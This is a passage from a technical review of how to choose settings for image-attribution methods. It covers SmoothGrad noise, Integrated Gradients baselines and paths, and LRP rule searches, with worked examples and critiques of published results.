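*Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) proposes a different sampling method, designed to maximise "explanation certainty". The method beat SmoothGrad, IG and the plain gradient on ImageNet, but the score was a lower bound on that same certainty, so the result isn't independent evidence that its explanations are better.

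*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids sampling by replacing the ReLU's hard on-off switch with a soft one that can be computed directly. The exact SmoothGrad value of min(x, 1) is a simple example of a soft switch. At x = 1.2 and σ = 0.2, the normal distribution gives 0.16 without any noisy copies. The method has no n to choose, but its soft switch still needs a width, which plays the same role as σ.

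Blurring the finished map is an alternative that takes less compute. Rao and colleagues found that blurred IG maps localized much better in the grid test than IG maps averaged over noisy copies. The same was true of gradient times input, except on ResNet18. Blurring lowered the scores somewhat in their stricter test, because it spread attribution into neighbouring images. This method also has a setting to tune, the width of the blur.

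### Filtering out high frequencies

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the speckle to the network's architecture. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so on the backward pass only that position receives a gradient, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar rise in fine detail at the pooling layers, so the pattern can't reflect anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the rise.

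Their method, FORGrad, removes fine patterns across the image from the gradient and keeps the coarse ones. The setting is the cut-off frequency, in cycles per image. They choose it separately for each network and attribution method:

1. Compute maps for 1,280 ImageNet images at many cut-offs, from no filtering to complete filtering.
2. Score each map by its insertion score minus its deletion score.
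3. Keep the cut-off with the highest average.

The table gives this score for ResNet50 on a different set of 1,280 images.

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The filtered plain gradient scored higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad and took 0.9 seconds per 100 images instead of 47. Filtering did not improve SquareGrad or VarGrad. Switching from SmoothGrad to squared gradients helped almost as much as filtering did, so the choice of averaging method deserves as much attention as σ.

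The gain from filtering may depend on the score used. Insertion and deletion may favour smooth maps for their smoothness alone, as ROAR and ROAD do. Filtering barely changed a second score, similar to Sensitivity-n, for any of the methods. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the second score's bias towards fine detail, which they confirmed with random maps. If the two scores are biased in opposite directions, neither can show whether the filtered maps are more faithful.

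FORGrad replaces a choice by eye with a search, but the best cut-off differed even between ResNets of different depths, so a new network needs a new search. With SmoothGrad, users still have to set the noise level σ and the number of samples n as well.

### A procedure for choosing σ

1. **Decide what the map is for.** Start with about 5% noise to debug a single network and 15–20% to look for patterns that should survive retraining. These are starting points, not tested optima.
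2. **Fix the form of the average.** Use signed gradients unless direction doesn't matter, and state whether any absolute values come before or after averaging.
3. **Try several noise levels**, for example 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40% of the range of pixel values. Apply the two-halves check at each level, so that sampling error doesn't count against the higher ones.
4. **Include a blurred plain gradient.** Score it with ROAD or deletion alongside the SmoothGrad maps. If it does as well, the noisy copies aren't worth their cost.
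5. **Show the map at half and at double the chosen σ.** If the top region moves, the explanation holds only for the chosen neighbourhood, and the reader needs to know its size.

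## Choosing the baseline, path and number of steps in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$, whereas SmoothGrad averages them over randomly perturbed copies of the image. IG then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, multiplying the gradients at any point on the line by these differences and summing over all pixels gives the rate at which the class score changes along the line at that point. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, so the IG attributions sum to this change, a property called completeness.

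Integrated Gradients requires the user to choose a baseline, a path and a number of steps, of which only the last is a numerical setting. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to approximately the class score.

### The number of steps

The m points in the sum approximating the integral can lie at the right end, the middle or the left end of each step. The table compares these options for the earlier example, min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, where the exact attribution is 1. The slope at the bend (x = 1) counts as 0, as in common software.

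| Steps | Right ends | Midpoints | Left ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the right end of each step. With one step, that point is the image itself, so IG from a zero baseline becomes gradient times input. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) likewise describes the gradient method as this special case of IG. The result for 50 midpoints is exact partly by luck, because the bend falls between two of them. With 49 midpoints, one lands on the bend and the sum is 0.98.

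The number of steps needed depends on where the score changes along the path. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, between a baseline and an image. The output rose quickly near the baseline and then stayed almost flat, so most of the equally spaced points contributed little. The same happens with min(x, 1) at x = 20 and a baseline of 0, where the function rises only in the first 5% of the path. A right-endpoint sum with 20 steps gives an attribution of 0 instead of 1, and even 300 steps give only 0.93.

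When the number of steps m is too small, the completeness check usually shows a gap between the sum of the attributions and $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest judging this gap relative to the size of the output, and they used 500 steps.

A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores for individual pixels, because errors can cancel. For example, with a baseline of zeros, the function min(x₁, 1) − min(x₂, 1) has exact attributions of +1 and −1 at x₁ = x₂ = 2. A one-step approximation that uses the gradient at the right end of the path gives 0 and 0, which still add up to the correct total of 0. It is therefore worth doubling m once more when the gap is small and comparing the two maps pixel by pixel.

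The check can also reveal programming errors. The IG code that Alber prints adds up 32 gradients but doesn't divide by 32, so the attributions are 32 times too large. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor, so the error isn't visible in the map.

But the gap can't be used to choose the baseline. With a baseline of 1, a single step with the gradient taken at its right end gives the exact attribution, 0, so the gap is zero. A user who picked the baseline with the smallest gap would therefore conclude that the input had no effect.

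### What each baseline assumes

Suppose a network recognises a dark object on a bright background with the score $S = x_b - x_o$, where $x_o$ is an object pixel and $x_b$ a background pixel. In the image, $x_o = 0$ (black) and $x_b = 1$ (white), so the score is 1. Because the score is linear, the path and the number of steps do not affect the attributions.

| Baseline | Object, background in the baseline | Baseline score | Attribution to object | Attribution to background |
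|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One noise image | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Maximum distance | 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The black, white and grey baselines all have a score of zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and all satisfy completeness. But the object receives none of the attribution with the black baseline, all of it with the white and half with the grey.

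**Black.** Choosing black means assuming that a black image contains no evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues call it the natural choice for object recognition because it shows no objects. But pixels that match the baseline score 0, so the black parts of a killer whale got no attribution in one of Sturmfels and colleagues' examples. This follows from the definition of a baseline, since IG shouldn't credit features that count as missing. It becomes a problem when the missing value means something. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a medical model that uses blood sugar. With a baseline of 0, a blood sugar of 0 gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

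A black baseline can also reverse the sign of an attribution. If the object pixel in the example is 0.2 instead of 0, its attribution is −0.2 with a black baseline and +0.8 with a white one. In their retina example, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline, found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores at the edges, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But a dark lesion could produce negative scores inside even if the network used its darkness as evidence. A second map with a light baseline would help separate the two explanations.

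With a white or grey baseline, IG also assigns zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline's colour. Alber computed IG maps of one photograph with baselines from black through grey to white, and the maps differed markedly, although none of these baselines contains an object.

**Mean.** Nielsen and colleagues list the dataset average as another option. This baseline assumes that an average image is neutral, and it gives little attribution to pixels close to the average. Users who subtract the average colour from their images and then set the baseline to zero are using an average baseline, perhaps without knowing it.

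With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, missing information means missing detail, which matches how people think of an unclear picture. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under the blur, so smooth surfaces score low and edges score high. The user also has to choose the blur width.

**Noise.** A baseline of random pixel values is based on the assumption that an image without structure contains no evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as an alternative to black but expect black to show edges more cleanly. If a noise pixel happens to be close in value to the image pixel, as it is for the object pixel in the table, the image pixel gets a low score by chance. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes this effect, and in the example uniform noise then gives each pixel 0.5, the same as mid-grey.

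The **maximum distance** baseline sets every pixel to whichever end of the valid range is farther from its value. No pixel can equal its baseline value, so none is automatically given zero attribution. But the baseline looks like a high-contrast negative of the image and still shows the object's shape. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore object that it doesn't represent missing information.

A baseline can have a near-zero score without being neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If this photograph is the baseline for an image of an elephant, the IG map could show features of the microscope.

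### Comparing baselines by removing pixels

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines with a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception V4 classified correctly. They replaced the deleted pixels with either the mean or pixels from a blurred copy of the image, and tracked the logit. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

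This last result shows a weakness of the comparison, which may favour a baseline that resembles the values used to replace removed pixels. Here, the baseline and the replacement values both use blurring to represent missing information. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether a uniform noise baseline would do better if noise also replaced the removed pixels, but they didn't test this. They also gave every method 500 samples, although averages over many baselines need more samples to converge. They describe their blur width and noise level as somewhat arbitrary.

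In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than a random map, possibly because ImageNet objects tend to be in the middle. They don't name a best baseline.

An experiment on an altered version of MNIST shows why the appearance of an attribution map is a poor guide to what the network uses. The brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it. IG averaged over training images highlighted the corner, while an edge detector outlined the digit and looked more convincing. IG with a black baseline could not have highlighted the corner for the digit 0, because that corner is black.

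### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attribution maps change when only the encoding of the image changes. They added a constant to the input and adjusted the network to cancel it, so the predictions and gradients stayed the same. They argue that the map should stay the same too. Gradient times input fails this test because it multiplies the gradient by the changed input. Whether IG passes depends on the baseline and the kind of shift.

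For example, the function min(x, 1) has an attribution of 1 at x = 2 with a baseline of 0. Suppose a user shifts the input to u = x − 1 and rewrites the function as min(u + 1, 1) to match. If the baseline stays at u = 0, the attribution falls to 0, because u = 0 corresponds to x = 1 and the user has changed the baseline without noticing. Moving the baseline to u = −1 restores the attribution to 1.

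*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that the test's comparison is unfair because the black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value, shifts with the input, while the zero baseline stays fixed. The maps stayed consistent when the zero baseline received the same uniform shift as the images. The formula guarantees this for any fixed shift applied to both, even one that differs from pixel to pixel, because neither $x - x'$ nor the gradients along the path change.

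*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) discusses a general version of this property, affine scale invariance. Attributions should stay the same when the input, baseline and model are all converted together, as in the paper's example of changing a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius. IG satisfies this, but a baseline of 0 is a different temperature in each unit.

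The reply defends IG convincingly, but the practical risk that Kindermans and colleagues point out remains. A user can avoid it by defining the baseline as an ordinary image, such as a black one, and preprocessing it the same way as the photograph. This also works when the shift differs between pixels, whereas an image with the lowest new value everywhere would no longer correspond to the original black image.

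### Averaging over training images

Averaging maps from several baselines can reduce the blind spots. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, cite a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the maps from a black and a white baseline. Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, uses images from the training set instead, on the grounds that black and white images are unlike anything the network has seen. It draws a new baseline and a new point on the path for every sample:

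$$EG_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right].$$

D is the distribution of baselines and U(0, 1) is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to $S_c(x)$ minus the average score of the baselines, so they explain how this image differs from a typical training image.

Expected Gradients averages attributions over a collection of baseline images, so the user chooses a collection instead of a single baseline. Suppose the function is min(x, 1), the input is 2, and half of the training inputs are 0 and half are 2. The attribution is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 2, so the average is 0.5. If 90% of the training inputs were 0, the average would be 0.9 for the same function and input. A user can also restrict the collection, for example to images of other classes, which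 again changes what the input is compared with. Averaging the training images first and using the result as a single baseline is not equivalent. With equal groups, that baseline would be 1 and the attribution would be 0 instead of 0.5.

Random sampling is also less accurate than regular steps. Even with the baseline fixed at 0, a random point on the path contributes either 2 or 0 to the average in this example. The standard error with 500 samples is 0.045, while 500 regular right-end steps have an error of 0.004. Reducing the standard error to 0.004 would take about 62,500 samples. Sturmfels and colleagues likewise found that Expected Gradients converged more slowly than IG, and they leave users to decide whether avoiding the blind spot justifies the slower convergence.

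Blends of two photographs are also unlike the training data, so realistic baselines don't keep the whole path realistic. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible because almost every background pixel differs from most of the baselines, so any noise in its gradient affects its attribution.

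Noise centred on the image makes a poor baseline distribution for Expected Gradients. The baselines average to the image, so in a linear model the expected attribution of every pixel is 0, however large its weight. Cutting the noise off at the ends of the valid range changes this, but the result then depends on where the cut falls. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the formula resembles SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, but the resemblance is misleading for signed scores, because in a linear model SmoothGrad times input gives each pixel its weight times its value.

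### Baselines computed from the model or the data

Other researchers try to derive the baseline instead of picking it by hand. *GANMEX* observes that the choice of baseline is typically an afterthought and that most methods default to a uniform colour. It also blames uniform baselines for maps that hardly changed when researchers randomised the network. Sundararajan and Taly's analysis of that test partly supports this, because the black baseline produced many zero scores. *GANMEX* uses a generative network to produce a baseline for explaining one class against another. The user no longer needs a neutral colour, but has to train a generator and name the comparison class. If the generator changes more of the image than the class requires, the map also includes those changes.

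The maximum-entropy baseline starts the path at an image for which the network's prediction is most uncertain. This baseline depends on the model rather than on the user's idea of an empty image. But a network can be maximally uncertain about many images, including ones with visible content, so the user still has to choose a method for finding one.

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* describes another scheme, which sets one baseline for the entire model and judges explanations by attribution error instead of the usual quality scores. A common baseline makes the maps of different images easier to compare, but it doesn't by itself determine what should count as missing. The black and white baselines in the two-pixel example differed in that choice.

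### Other paths

IG moves all pixels from the baseline to the image at the same pace. A path method can use any other route γ between the same two points:

$$A_i^\gamma(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness holds for every path, so it can't be used to choose the path either. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is the smaller value, so it gets the whole output of 1. If x₁ rises to 1 first and x₂ follows, the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ gets the whole output. Averaging over this order and the reverse gives each input ½. This average is the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either the straight-line result or the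 average is somewhat subjective.

**Blur IG**, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually removes the blur, which avoids introducing new content through a separate baseline image. The user still has to choose the maximum blur and the spacing of the steps. A pixel's value can both rise and fall along this path. For example, a black dot in a white patch on a dark image may start dark grey, become lighter as the patch emerges, and then turn black. A pixel can therefore get a nonzero score even if its first and last values are equal, which is impossible with the straight-line path.

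**Guided IG** (Kapishnikov et al., 2021, *Guided Integrated Gradients*) adapts the path to the network. It moves the least important pixels from their baseline values to their input values first, to avoid the noise that builds up along the straight line. In the paper's flower pot example, less of the attribution fell outside the object. This suggests a cleaner map, but not necessarily a more faithful one, since the network may have used the surroundings. Black pixels still score zero with a black baseline because their values never change. Each step also depends on the gradients at the previous one, so a computer can't process all the points in parallel as it can for IG.

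The table lists the settings that each alternative removes and adds.

| Method | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of black and white | Choice of one colour | Choice of colours to average |
| Expected Gradients | Single baseline, regular steps | Collection of images, number of samples |
| Maximum-entropy baseline | Baseline chosen by hand | Way of finding an uncertain input |
| GANMEX | Uniform baseline | Generator, comparison class |
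| Blur IG | Separate baseline image, straight path | Greatest blur, spacing of blur levels |
| Guided IG | Straight path | Rule for the order and pace of the pixels |

### Whether the axioms single out the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice of path with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution method should have. Their argument has two steps. First, only path methods satisfy all of the following:

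- completeness
- implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions)
- linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions)
- dummy (an input that never affects the output scores 0)

Second, IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. This means that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value as each other in the image and in the baseline.

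Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first step is wrong as stated. It relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. Without those restrictions, the axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, take the function x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), and a path that raises x₁, raises x₂, lowers x₁, lowers x₂, and then raises x₁ and x₂ again, one at a time in that order. The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to the correct total of 1, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in this range.

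To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may get a negative score if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which no input moves back towards its baseline value. The proof covers smooth networks and, under some technical conditions, networks with ReLUs. IG and Shapley–Shubik both belong to this class. Guided IG doesn't, because its path depends on the network, which generally breaks linearity.

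In 2021, Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs have equal values. A method could follow the straight line when they are equal and otherwise raise the smaller input first. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), this method would attribute the whole output to x₂, while IG attributes it all to x₁, yet it would still satisfy symmetry. The original proof doesn't rule out such methods because it considers the path only for an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros.

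Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units change. Measuring x₂ in units three times as large turns (1, 3) into (1, 1), where symmetry requires a straight path, so the path to (1, 3) must also be straight. IG is therefore the only monotone single-path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

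Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is the unique method satisfying other sets of axioms. One of these specifies how a method must divide the output among the inputs when the function is a product of powers. For x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zeros, IG gives ⅔ of the output to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value gives each half. Neither division is an error, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They regard the axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

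The straight path thus has a sound justification for a user who accepts the added axioms, but it doesn't make the maps stable. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zeros, IG attributes the whole output to x₁ at (1.01, 1) and to x₂ at (1, 1.01). At (1, 1), the derivative doesn't exist anywhere on the path, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. All of these theorems also assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

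### Choosing the settings in practice

A user can choose the baseline by phrasing the explanation as a comparison, such as "why does this scan score higher than a blurred copy of it?" or "than an average training scan?" If no single comparison is obviously right, maps from a black and a white baseline show how much the attributions depend on the baseline's colour. If a region scores highly with only one of them, the caption needs to name the baseline. When a removal test is used to compare baselines, at least one of the values that replace removed pixels should differ in kind from every baseline being compared.

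The straight path is a reasonable default because its formal properties are well understood and it adds no settings. Blur IG or Guided IG should replace it only if they score higher on faithfulness, not just because their maps look cleaner. For the number of steps, 50 midpoints are a practical start. The user can double them until the completeness gap is below 5% of the output difference and the map stops changing. If the output difference is close to zero, it is better to compare the gap with the size of the class score. This check must be repeated for each baseline, because changing the baseline moves the steep part of the path.

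## Searching for settings automatically

The procedures in earlier sections compare a few values for one setting at a time. This isn't practical for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), because every layer can have its own propagation rule and each rule has its own constants. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so even six values of one constant per layer give 6¹⁶ (about 2.8 trillion) combinations. Some researchers therefore use a search algorithm, which generates many combinations, scores the resulting maps and keeps the combinations that score best.

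### The propagation rules

Every LRP rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below it. The rules differ mainly in how they treat positive and negative contributions. The ε rule treats both alike. The **γ rule** enlarges the positive weights:

$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(w_{ji}+\gamma w_{ji}^{+})}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}(w_{ji'}+\gamma w_{ji'}^{+})}\,r_j$$

Here $w^+$ is $w$ if $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting γ = 0 gives the ε rule with ε = 0. As γ grows, the negative weights matter less.

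The **αβ rule** shares out relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$r_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_iw_{ji})^{+}}{\sum_{i'}(x_{i'}w_{ji'})^{+}}-\beta\,\frac{(x_iw_{ji})^{-}}{\sum_{i'}(x_{i'}w_{ji'})^{-}}\right)r_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The superscripts + and − stand for the sizes of the positive and negative parts. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions, and the γ rule approaches this version as γ grows.

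The table compares the rules for a unit with a relevance of 1 and two inputs, each with an activation of 1. The weights are 2 and −1 in the middle column and 2 and −1.8 in the last column, where the contributions therefore nearly cancel.

| Rule | Shares for weights 2 and −1 | Shares for weights 2 and −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (ε rule with tiny ε) | 2, −1 | 10, −9 |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.67, −0.67 | 3.57, −2.57 |
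| γ = 1 | 1.33, −0.33 | 1.82, −0.82 |
| γ → ∞ (α = 1, β = 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| ε rule with ε = 1 | 1, −0.5 | 1.67, −1.5 |

When contributions nearly cancel, the rule with γ = 0 gives both inputs scores far larger than the relevance it divides, and this can repeat at every layer. A higher γ keeps the scores smaller but gives less weight to the counter-evidence. With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative inputs always get −1 in total, however strong they are. A large ε loses some of the relevance, so the shares in the last row add up to only 0.5 and 0.17.

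*HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to vision transformers, likewise describes maps at γ = 0 as noisy and uses γ = 0.25 as its general value. It notes that the shares add up to the full relevance for every γ, and concludes that γ trades visual quality against the balance of signs, not against validity. Because the total is always the same, a user can't choose γ by checking the sum, just as completeness can't help to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients (IG).

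But the individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. In the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + y, the input x never affects the output. Yet at x = y = 1, the γ rule gives x a score of 0 at γ = 0 and 0.33 at γ = 1, and the score approaches 0.5 as γ grows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also warns that some LRP rules give relevance to inputs that have no effect.

Software packages can also differ in what γ multiplies. *HiLRP* enlarges positive weights, while *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) enlarges positive contributions. The two versions agree after a ReLU, where no activation is negative. They can differ at the input pixels, which may be negative after preprocessing, and inside transformers. For example, an input of −1 with a weight of −1 contributes +1, and only the second version enlarges it. The same γ may therefore produce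 different maps in different packages.

### Which rule for which layer

Users commonly combine several rules in one network. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues tested two such combinations from the literature, ε+ and α2β1, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022). Both use the ε rule in the fully connected layers. In the convolutional layers, ε+ uses α = 1 and β = 0, and α2β1 uses α = 2 and β = 1.

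*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that mixed rules give more faithful maps than any single rule. There is less agreement on which layers should use each rule. The same paper assigns the γ rule to the upper layers of a classifier, but the search by Pahde and colleagues favoured high values of γ in the layers nearest the pixels. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) say that the usual assignment of rules to layers in VGG-16 rests on theoretical reasoning that nobody has rigorously validated.

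Good values of γ also vary widely. *HiLRP* uses 0.25 for vision transformers and a lower value for the convolutional parts of hybrid networks. *Playing the network backward* searched for the γ that best located objects with the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and selected γ = 2.

### Folding batch normalization into its neighbours

The way a network is written can change its LRP map, even if the function it computes stays the same. Batch normalization is the usual cause. After training, such a layer only subtracts a constant μ, multiplies by a constant s and adds a constant t. Developers can therefore fold it into the linear or convolutional layer before it:

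$$s\,(w\cdot x+b-\mu)+t=(sw)\cdot x+\big(s(b-\mu)+t\big)$$

Folding a normalization layer into the linear layer before it can change the map, even though the predictions stay the same. Suppose the linear layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, the normalization layer adds 1, and both inputs are 1. Suppose also that α = 1, β = 0, and constants take their share of the relevance. When the layers are separate, the normalization layer passes half of its relevance to the linear layer, and x₁ gets all of that half. After folding, x₁ contributes 2 and the constant contributes 1, so x₁ gets two thirds. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG give the same map either way because they depend only on the function the network computes.

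In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, the normalization directly follows a convolution, so folding it into that convolution is easy. In DenseNet, a ReLU separates the normalization from the next convolution. To make folding possible there, Pahde and colleagues swap the normalization and the ReLU, and change the ReLU's threshold from 0 to the value that the normalization maps to 0.

They compared the maps before and after folding on images from 50 ImageNet classes. The table shows how fast the class score fell as they blurred the most relevant regions (higher is better) and how much the map changed when they slightly altered the image (lower is better).

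| Network | Rules | Faithfulness, before → after | Sensitivity to the image, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ε+ | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| VGG-16 | α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | ε+ | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| ResNet-18 | α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
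| DenseNet-121 | ε+ | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.19 |
| DenseNet-121 | α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.65 → 0.28 |

Folding helped DenseNet a great deal. On the other three networks it made the maps slightly less stable, and on EfficientNet it made the α2β1 maps much less faithful. It usually improved localization, but not for α2β1 on EfficientNet. LRP users should therefore treat folding as a defining setting and test it together with the rules.

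### A grid search over γ

Pahde and colleagues then searched for good values of γ on a VGG-13 network with batch normalization. To keep the number of combinations manageable, they divided the layers into four groups (early, middle and late convolutions, and fully connected layers) and used one γ per group. Each γ could be 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. This gave 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, or 2,592 when tested with and without folding.

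They scored each combination for faithfulness, localization, sparseness, robustness to small changes in the image, and randomization. The randomization score measures how similar the map stays when LRP explains a random other class instead. The results depended on the layer and the score:

- The γ of the early layers largely determined robustness, and the other groups had no effect on it.
- The γ of the classifier had the most influence on the randomization score.
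- The best early γ for faithfulness depended on whether the network was folded.
- High values in the early layers gave less noisy maps and improved faithfulness, localization and sparseness.
- Each score favoured a different combination overall, and the winning maps looked different.

A small example suggests why the classifier matters so much for randomization. Suppose three filters are equally active, with weights of 2, 1 and −1 for "cat" and 2, −1 and 1 for "dog". At γ = 0, the relevance is (1, 0.5, −0.5) for the cat and (1, −0.5, 0.5) for the dog, with a cosine similarity of 0.33. As γ grows, these approach (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.67, 0, 0.33), and the similarity rises toward 0.8 because the negative evidence, which accounts for much of the difference between the classes, disappears.

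The earlier experiment supports this explanation. Pahde and colleagues also tested Excitation Backprop, which amounts to using α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer. It differs from ε+ only in the classifier, but its randomization score on the folded VGG-16 was 1.00, against 0.54 for ε+, which means its map hardly depended on the class.

The general patterns are more reliable than the winning combinations. Each point in the charts of Pahde and colleagues averages over all 216 combinations of values for the other three groups, which reduces the influence of chance. But these averages hide interactions between groups, so combining the best value for each group may not give the best result. Pahde and colleagues don't mention checking the winning combinations on separate images, and they tested γ on only one network.

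### EVO-LRP

A grid becomes too large if every layer has its own value. Zhang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws sets of values from a normal distribution, scores the maps they produce, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best sets. This doesn't require the score to be differentiable. They used one rule throughout VGG-16, with a separate value for each layer. Each search tried 100 sets per round for up to 300 rounds, or up to 30,000 sets in total.

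The values were tuned on 64 ImageNet images, and the result was compared with four untuned methods. LRP-0 is the ε rule with ε = 0.

| Method | Faithfulness "correlation" (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| IG | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
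| Tuned ε rule | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Tuned αβ rule | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

Zhang and colleagues report strong results for the tuned αβ rule, but their faithfulness figures can't be right as described. They define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, yet they report 1.46 for their method and 2.24 for LIME. The code may instead compute a covariance, which isn't scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the scores in a map by 10 would then multiply its faithfulness by 10. At each unit, the absolute shares under the αβ rule add up to 2α − 1, so a search could then raise faithfulness simply by increasing α.

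The other two scores have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues state that average sensitivity lies between 0 and 1, but their value for LRP-0 is 1.16. Their printed formula for sparseness divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is never below 1 and is *highest* for an evenly spread map. The reported values lie between 0.245 and 0.723, so the code must use a different formula.

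The three scores for each tuned rule also seem to come from separate searches, because Zhang and colleagues describe the searches as single-objective and show a different map for each objective. If so, the table doesn't show that any one set of values achieves all three scores. Searches that optimised two scores at once came close to the separate results, for example with 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.672 for sparseness. A good compromise may therefore exist, but no search optimised all three scores, and the results for each pair don't include the third score.

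The tuning and test images may overlap. Zhang and colleagues drew the 64 tuning images at random from ImageNet 2012 and tested on its validation set, but did not say whether they excluded the tuning images from the test. Sharing 64 images would hardly matter if they tested on all 50,000 validation images, but it could noticeably raise the average if they tested on a few hundred.

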